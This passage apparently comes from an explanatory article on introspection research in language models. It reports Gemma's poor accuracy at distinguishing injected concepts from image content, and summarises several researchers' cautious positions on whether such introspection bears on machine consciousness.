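Gemma was also poor at telling injected thoughts from things in the picture. When the injection was twice as strong as usual, it reported seeing the injected concept in the grey picture on 51% of trials. It correctly reported and named the injected thought on 35% of trials with the grey picture, but on only 3% when the picture showed a real object. It never identified the thought correctly when it was asked about injected thoughts before being asked what was in the picture.

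### What the researchers claim about consciousness

None of these researchers claims to have shown that a model is conscious. Lindsey describes the ability as "functional introspective awareness", stresses that it is highly unreliable, and leaves open whether models have subjective experience. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that a model can report an intervention. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence that models monitor their own states, but allow that they might.

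Lederman and Mahowald note that on one higher-order theory, introspective access may be enough for conscious experience, but they take no position on whether their models have the right kind of access. On Block's distinction between access and experience, even perfect detection would be evidence only of access. Lindsey also warns that concept injection puts models in a situation unlike any they meet in training or ordinary use, so a model that detects an injected pattern may still be unable to report the states that normally produce its answers.
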